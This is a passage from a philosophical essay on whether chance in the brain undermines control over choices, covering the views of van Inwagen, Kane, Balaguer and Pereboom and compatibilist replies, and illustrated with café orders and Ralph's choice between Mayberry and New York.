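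Premise 3 implies that she doesn't control even the 990 teas, because any of them could have been a coffee. That is hard to believe. A basketball player who makes 99% of her free throws controls the ones that go in, even though a slight tremor could have spoiled any of them, so control doesn't seem to require certainty. The comparison is less helpful for the coffees. When the player misses, she has failed to do what she was trying to do, and nobody says she chose to miss, whereas the woman in the café seems to have chosen coffee.

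Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, asks what we should think if someone had actually run the replays and counted. The share of teas might settle at some number between 0 and 1, which would make the choice look random. But it's not clear which other result would look better. If she ordered tea every time, we might suspect that earlier events determined it. If the share never settled, her choices would seem even less orderly. The frequencies therefore don't add much to the argument. They illustrate that nothing in the past determined the choice, which libertarians already believe, and the argument still needs premise 3 to get from there to a lack of control.

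### When chance only supplies the options

According to one commentary, van Inwagen mistakenly treats random possibilities as direct causes of actions. In two-stage models, chance only helps to supply the possibilities, and the person picks one. As Hills (2019) recounts in *Neurocognitive free will*, the philosopher Karl Popper said in a 1977 lecture that a choice could select from a random repertoire "without being random in its turn".

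Supporters of these models disagree about how random the first stage has to be. Daniel Dennett, who proposed one in 1978, thinks pseudo-random numbers would be enough. Alfred Mele's version has an undetermined first stage and a determined second one, though he takes no position on whether determinism is true. The biologist Martin Heisenberg sees a similar combination in animals, which produce some behaviour at random and keep what works. Bob Doyle, who runs The Information Philosopher, looks for quantum randomness in faulty perceptions and memories as well as in what comes to mind. He allows that a little of it might affect the evaluation too, where it would look like irrationality or weakness of will.

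In a two-stage model, the result of a replay depends on how far back it starts. Suppose a host asks the woman, who prefers tea, what she would like to drink, and she has to think of the options herself. If 1,000 replays start before she has thought of anything, tea comes to mind in 900 and she asks for it. In the other 100, she thinks only of coffee and asks for that. If the replays start once she has both drinks in mind, she asks for tea every time. Chance affects which drinks she considers, but once she has considered both, her reasons alone determine her choice.

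This is the models' main attraction, but it doesn't help her on the 100 replays where she asks for coffee. On those replays she would have preferred tea, but by bad luck she didn't think of it. Doyle answers that she can "think again" if nothing so far is good enough. Dennett adds that people stop deliberating knowing that they could have gone on, and accept responsibility for stopping. As with the cities, though, both answers help most when she has time and a reason to look further.

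Robert Kane objects to the second stage, in which the person chooses among the options. He accepts two-stage models for practical matters such as what to drink, but he thinks that moral choices need more. If a person's reasons determine her choice once she has the options, she could not have chosen differently with those same options and reasons. A defender can reply that being guided by her reasons in this way is control. When her reasons clearly favour tea, it would be strange to want the power to order coffee anyway. This reply seems right about tea, but less obviously right about choices where her reasons conflict and neither set is stronger.

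Two-stage models are appealing because the agent can evaluate thoughts that arise by chance and reject a bad one for a better one. The unconscious-selection hypothesis lacks this safeguard because it places chance after the candidate actions have formed, when only a veto could correct a bad selection.

### Trying to do two things at once

Kane puts chance in the conflict between the agent's motives. His best-known example is a businesswoman on her way to work who sees someone being assaulted. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to work. In his earlier writings, two processes in her brain work toward the two decisions at the same time, each making the other less certain to succeed, rather like two accumulators in a race. Whichever process wins, she has succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons she had. This distinguishes her from the basketball player, for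 whom a miss is always a failure.

It is odd to say that someone is trying to make each of two incompatible decisions, and in *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism*, Kane (2021) no longer claims that the efforts happen at once. He borrows van Inwagen's example of John, who is thinking of stealing from a church poor box. John needs the money badly, but he knows that it helps people who may need it as much as he does. At some point his reasons lean towards stealing, and he makes an effort to choose it. His moral qualms make the outcome of that effort undetermined. He chooses to steal if the effort succeeds, but otherwise he goes on thinking, without having chosen anything yet.

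Kane uses this revision to answer Mele's objection about luck. Mele had objected that if different choices could follow from exactly the same past, nothing about the agent would explain why she made one and not the other. Kane answers that on his view different choices can't follow at the same moment. If the effort to steal fails, the agent has not thereby decided to be honest.

The luck seems to have only moved, to whether an effort to choose succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that John's effort to choose stealing would succeed 70% of the time. If we rewind to that effort 1,000 times, he decides to steal in about 700 replays and keeps thinking in about 300. Suppose that within another hour, he steals in 100 of those 300 and walks away in 200. The same starting point has then led to theft in 800 replays and honesty in 200. In those 200, John's further thoughts explain why he walked away,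 but he had time for them because his effort happened to fail.

Kane admits that something arbitrary remains. He compares John to a novelist whose heroine reaches a crisis before the novelist has fully worked out her character. What she has done so far permits several continuations but requires none of them. John is both the author and the character, and his reasons for either choice can be "good enough" without being decisive. By choosing, he helps make himself one kind of person. This explains well why either choice would make sense as John's, but not why he became a thief rather than an honest man. Kane thinks the past can't completely explain a choice of this kind. The philosopher David Palmer (2025) still lists control over undetermined actions among the central worries about libertarian views in his review of Kane's last book, *The Complex Tapestry of Free Will*.

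Kane's defence covers only some of the choices discussed so far. A woman naming a city feels no conflict between Osaka and Lisbon and makes no effort to overcome one, so her choice isn't self-forming in his sense. He doesn't need every choice to be self-forming, because he thinks free will requires undetermined choices only at some points in a life.

### A choice that is random and still one's own

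Mark Balaguer sets a weaker requirement than Kane does. He defines a torn decision as one in which a person has reasons for several options, feels that none is clearly best and decides without resolving the conflict. In *Replies to McKenna, Pereboom, and Kane* (2012), he doesn't see why agonising over such a decision would make it more one's own.

His example is Ralph, who is torn between staying in Mayberry and moving to New York. In New York he could play for the Giants and star on Broadway. In Mayberry he could marry Robbi Anna and manage the local hot-dog restaurant. He decides on New York, and if God replayed the moment 100 times he would choose each place about 50 times. Balaguer argues that the decision was still Ralph's if three things are true of it:

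- Ralph made it consciously and on purpose.
- It came from his conscious reasons and thoughts.
- Nothing outside those reasons and thoughts had any significant influence on which option he chose.

In that case Ralph did it, and nothing made him do it. Balaguer doesn't think chance alone is enough for free will. He points out that if Martians were manipulating Ralph's decisions, a little randomness between the Martians and Ralph's brain would not make him free.

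Kane objects that quantum events in Ralph's brain, not Ralph, would settle the matter. Balaguer replies that those events are parts of the decision. Suppose a baseball wins a throwing contest by going through the hole in the middle of a target. It is true both that the baseball settled the contest and that its particles did, because the ball consists of those particles. In the same way, if the decision consists of quantum events, they can settle it without taking the decision away from Ralph.

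This reply is persuasive only if the random events belong to the conscious choice, as Balaguer himself says. If a nonconscious brain event just before the choice significantly affects which option Ralph takes, that event has partly settled the matter, and Ralph has less conscious control. The unconscious-selection hypothesis describes something very close to this. Balaguer also thinks that decisions probably take some time, so a defender could count the random event as the first part of the decision. But if the selection was complete before awareness, the conscious part of the decision did not help to settle it. The claim that selection comes before awareness seriously damages this libertarian defence, although a compatibilist such as Velmans can accept it without much trouble.

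Balaguer (2009), in *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, describes a range of cases between a wholly undetermined choice and a wholly determined one. A weaker unconscious influence, such as a bias that shifted Ralph's odds from 50–50 to 60–40, would reduce this kind of freedom without removing it.

The views therefore differ about what would happen if we rewound a choice to the last moment before the selection:

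| | What the replays would show | Where consciousness comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage models | The same choice every time, if no chance leaks into the evaluation | Usually in evaluating the options |
| Kane's current view | The same choice, or no choice yet | In the effort to choose |
| Balaguer, for a torn decision | Each option about equally often | In the choice itself |
| The unconscious-selection hypothesis | Each option as often as its odds imply | After the selection |

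In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish undetermined choices from outcomes that someone has openly randomised. If Ralph had a tiny quantum coin in his skull that sent him to New York or kept him in Mayberry whenever he was torn, the replays would look the same as before. Balaguer could say that the coin is outside Ralph's conscious thought, while the undetermined events in an ordinary choice are not. A defender of the unconscious-selection hypothesis can't give that answer, because its random event is outside conscious thought too. The defender can say that the event occurs in Ralph's own brain, but that doesn't show he controls it, since a seizure would also occur there.

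### Pereboom's disappearing agent

Derk Pereboom doubts that even Balaguer's Ralph has enough control. He objects to event-causal libertarianism, the view that earlier events, such as having a desire or a belief, cause free choices without determining them. In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, he describes a woman whose moral motives favour one action and whose self-interest favours another equally strongly. These motives make each decision equally likely, so they don't settle which one she makes. Event-causal libertarians hold that only events can cause anything, and no other relevant events are left. Pereboom concludes that nothing settles which decision she makes, so she doesn't settle it either.

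To settle which drink she orders, in Pereboom's sense, the woman must determine which action occurs and make the difference to which one it is. An even tie is his clearest case, but the problem also arises when the odds are uneven. When they are 990 to 10, her reasons strongly favour tea, but they still leave coffee possible and don't settle which drink she orders this time.

Balaguer answers that the conscious choice settles it. Randolph Clarke similarly suggests that making the decision is enough to settle it. Pereboom objects that an event doesn't cause itself, so the fact that a decision occurred can't show that anyone exercised causal control over it. Mele and Laura Ekstrom add that people, not events, make decisions, just as Sam, not his beliefs or skills, sinks a free throw. Pereboom agrees that we talk this way, but someone who thinks that all causation is between events still has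 to say which events in Sam are the causes. In *On a Disappearing Agent Argument* (2024), Mele returns to the dispute and concentrates on the notion of settling.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "control", as Balaguer more or less concedes. He says that Ralph lacks the kind of control Pereboom asks for but has another kind that is still worth wanting. He also presses Pereboom on what would be better. If Ralph himself, and not some event in him, has to cause the choice, we can ask what caused Ralph to cause it.

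Agent-causal libertarians accept that nothing determined the agent's choice. They think a person, as a persisting thing, can cause a choice, not just through the events in her. Pereboom believes such a power would solve the problem of control, but he doubts that anyone has it. Suppose physics gives each of 1,000 possible actions a probability of 0.32. We should expect about 320 of them to happen, give or take 15. If free agents settled every case themselves, it would be a wild coincidence for their choices to keep matching the physical odds.

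The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes "noncausal" theories, which start from basic mental actions such as decisions and hold that these can be free without being caused. Pereboom replies that making something happen sounds like causing it, and that a theory without causes has to explain control in some other way. He concludes that people probably lack the free will that would make them deserve blame.

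### What a tie-break costs

Chance in the selection is less of a problem for a compatibilist. If the woman likes tea and coffee equally, she could toss a coin and lose nothing she cares about. She would still control whether she has a drink, whether it is one she likes and whether she sends it back. A random event in her brain would settle the choice just as well as the coin, and faster. Pereboom himself notes that a determinist could allow for something like a throw of dice in the rare cases where a person's motives don't settle what she does.

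The donation experiment gives a rough idea of how little people lose to noise when options are not equal. On the hard pairs, people chose a charity they had rated one point lower 17% of the time. If noise caused all of those choices, people lost an average of 0.17 rating points per choice, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. On the easy pairs, they rarely chose the lower-rated charity, and the average loss per choice was roughly 0.04 to 0.06 points, compared with at least 2 for a coin toss.

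This doesn't cover Ralph so easily. When two drinks are tied, a free biscuit with the coffee should decide it, but another ten dollars towards moving expenses would not make Ralph choose New York. Unlike two similar drinks, his options are good in such different ways that he can't rank them. A coin toss wouldn't give him something worse by his own standards, but it would settle a choice that will change the rest of his life.

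The compatibilist has a fairly strong reply. If Ralph's reasons really don't settle his choice, something else will. In a deterministic world, it might be the weather that morning, or which city he thought about last. It is hard to see why he would have more control if the weather determined his choice than if a random event did. The reply doesn't give Ralph the full control that Pereboom asks for, but it suggests that chance isn't the reason he lacks it.

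### Two books from 2023

The biologist Robert Sapolsky would take the last point further. In *Determined* (2023), he argues that biology and circumstances, none of which a person chose, produce everything she does. To prove him wrong, he says, someone would have to find a neuron that acts independently of its whole biological past. The philosopher John Martin Fischer, in a review also titled *Determined*, thinks this is the wrong test. A neuron that fired for no reason would be random, which wouldn't help give a person control, and Sapolsky himself argues that quantum randomness can't produce free will. Fischer adds that Sapolsky gives no argument against compatibilists, who think free will doesn't need such a neuron, and never discusses theories like Kane's, which try to build control out of indeterminacy.

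Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist, reached the opposite conclusion in *Free Agents* (2023). He describes free will as an evolved biological function that depends on many parts of the brain working properly. In *Undetermined* (2025), his reply to Sapolsky, he rejects the idea that the mind is a preset algorithm that produces a single answer for every situation. People meet situations that nothing could have fully prepared them for, and he thinks they "tune the algorithm" as they go.

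Tuning of this kind is good evidence of control, but not that anything in the brain is undetermined, since a deterministic system could also adjust itself. Sapolsky accepts that most people can usually choose something consciously, foresee the result and know that nobody forced them. He doubts that this is the freedom that matters when we judge people, because they did not choose what made them want what they want. That objection applies whether or not chance plays a part, since a random event gives people no more say over their upbringing than a determined one does.

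### Shaping the lottery and correcting it

Even if the final selection is random, a person can affect which options are available. Hills argues that conscious effort controls how widely the mind searches. When people try to produce a random sequence of numbers, their sequences are more predictable if they are under time pressure, are doing a second demanding task, or have damage to the brain areas involved in deliberate control. Hills takes this as evidence that consciousness regulates how unpredictable people are. It might do so by adding randomness or by suppressing habits, such as saying "four" after "three", and either would give a person some control over how varied her options are.

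He also builds on the reply that Libet's participants had consciously decided to take part, by suggesting that consciousness starts the random process itself. Similarly, someone who wants a name for a new puppy starts a search that brings up names she didn't select in advance. But he goes too far when he says that healthy people always make the choice most consistent with their identity, on the grounds that they construct that identity while deliberating. If deliberating about Osaka makes her the kind of person who would choose Osaka, no choice could be out of character.

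She also influences the odds. The café replays are hypothetical, but she may well order a drink on a thousand real mornings, and if her reasons make tea 99% likely, she will order tea on about 990 of them. She doesn't control on which ten she orders coffee, but she controls the habit and could change it by sleeping better. For choices that people make repeatedly, control over the odds gives them most of what they could want. But Ralph moves to New York only once, so even with good odds he may get the less likely outcome, with no later draws to balance it.

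A person can still change their mind after a random selection. Suppose a woman who wants tea orders it 990 times out of 1,000 and orders coffee by mistake the other ten times. If she notices nine of those mistakes before the waiter leaves, she orders tea 999 times in the end. She can correct a mistake even if the selection was random and she learned of it late, as long as she has some way to notice that it was wrong. Changing her mind wouldn't help if the options were perfectly tied, because neither choice would be a mistake. How much a person can correct also depends on what the first choice has already changed. Ralph can give up Broadway after a year and go home to Mayberry, but Robbi Anna may have married someone else by then.
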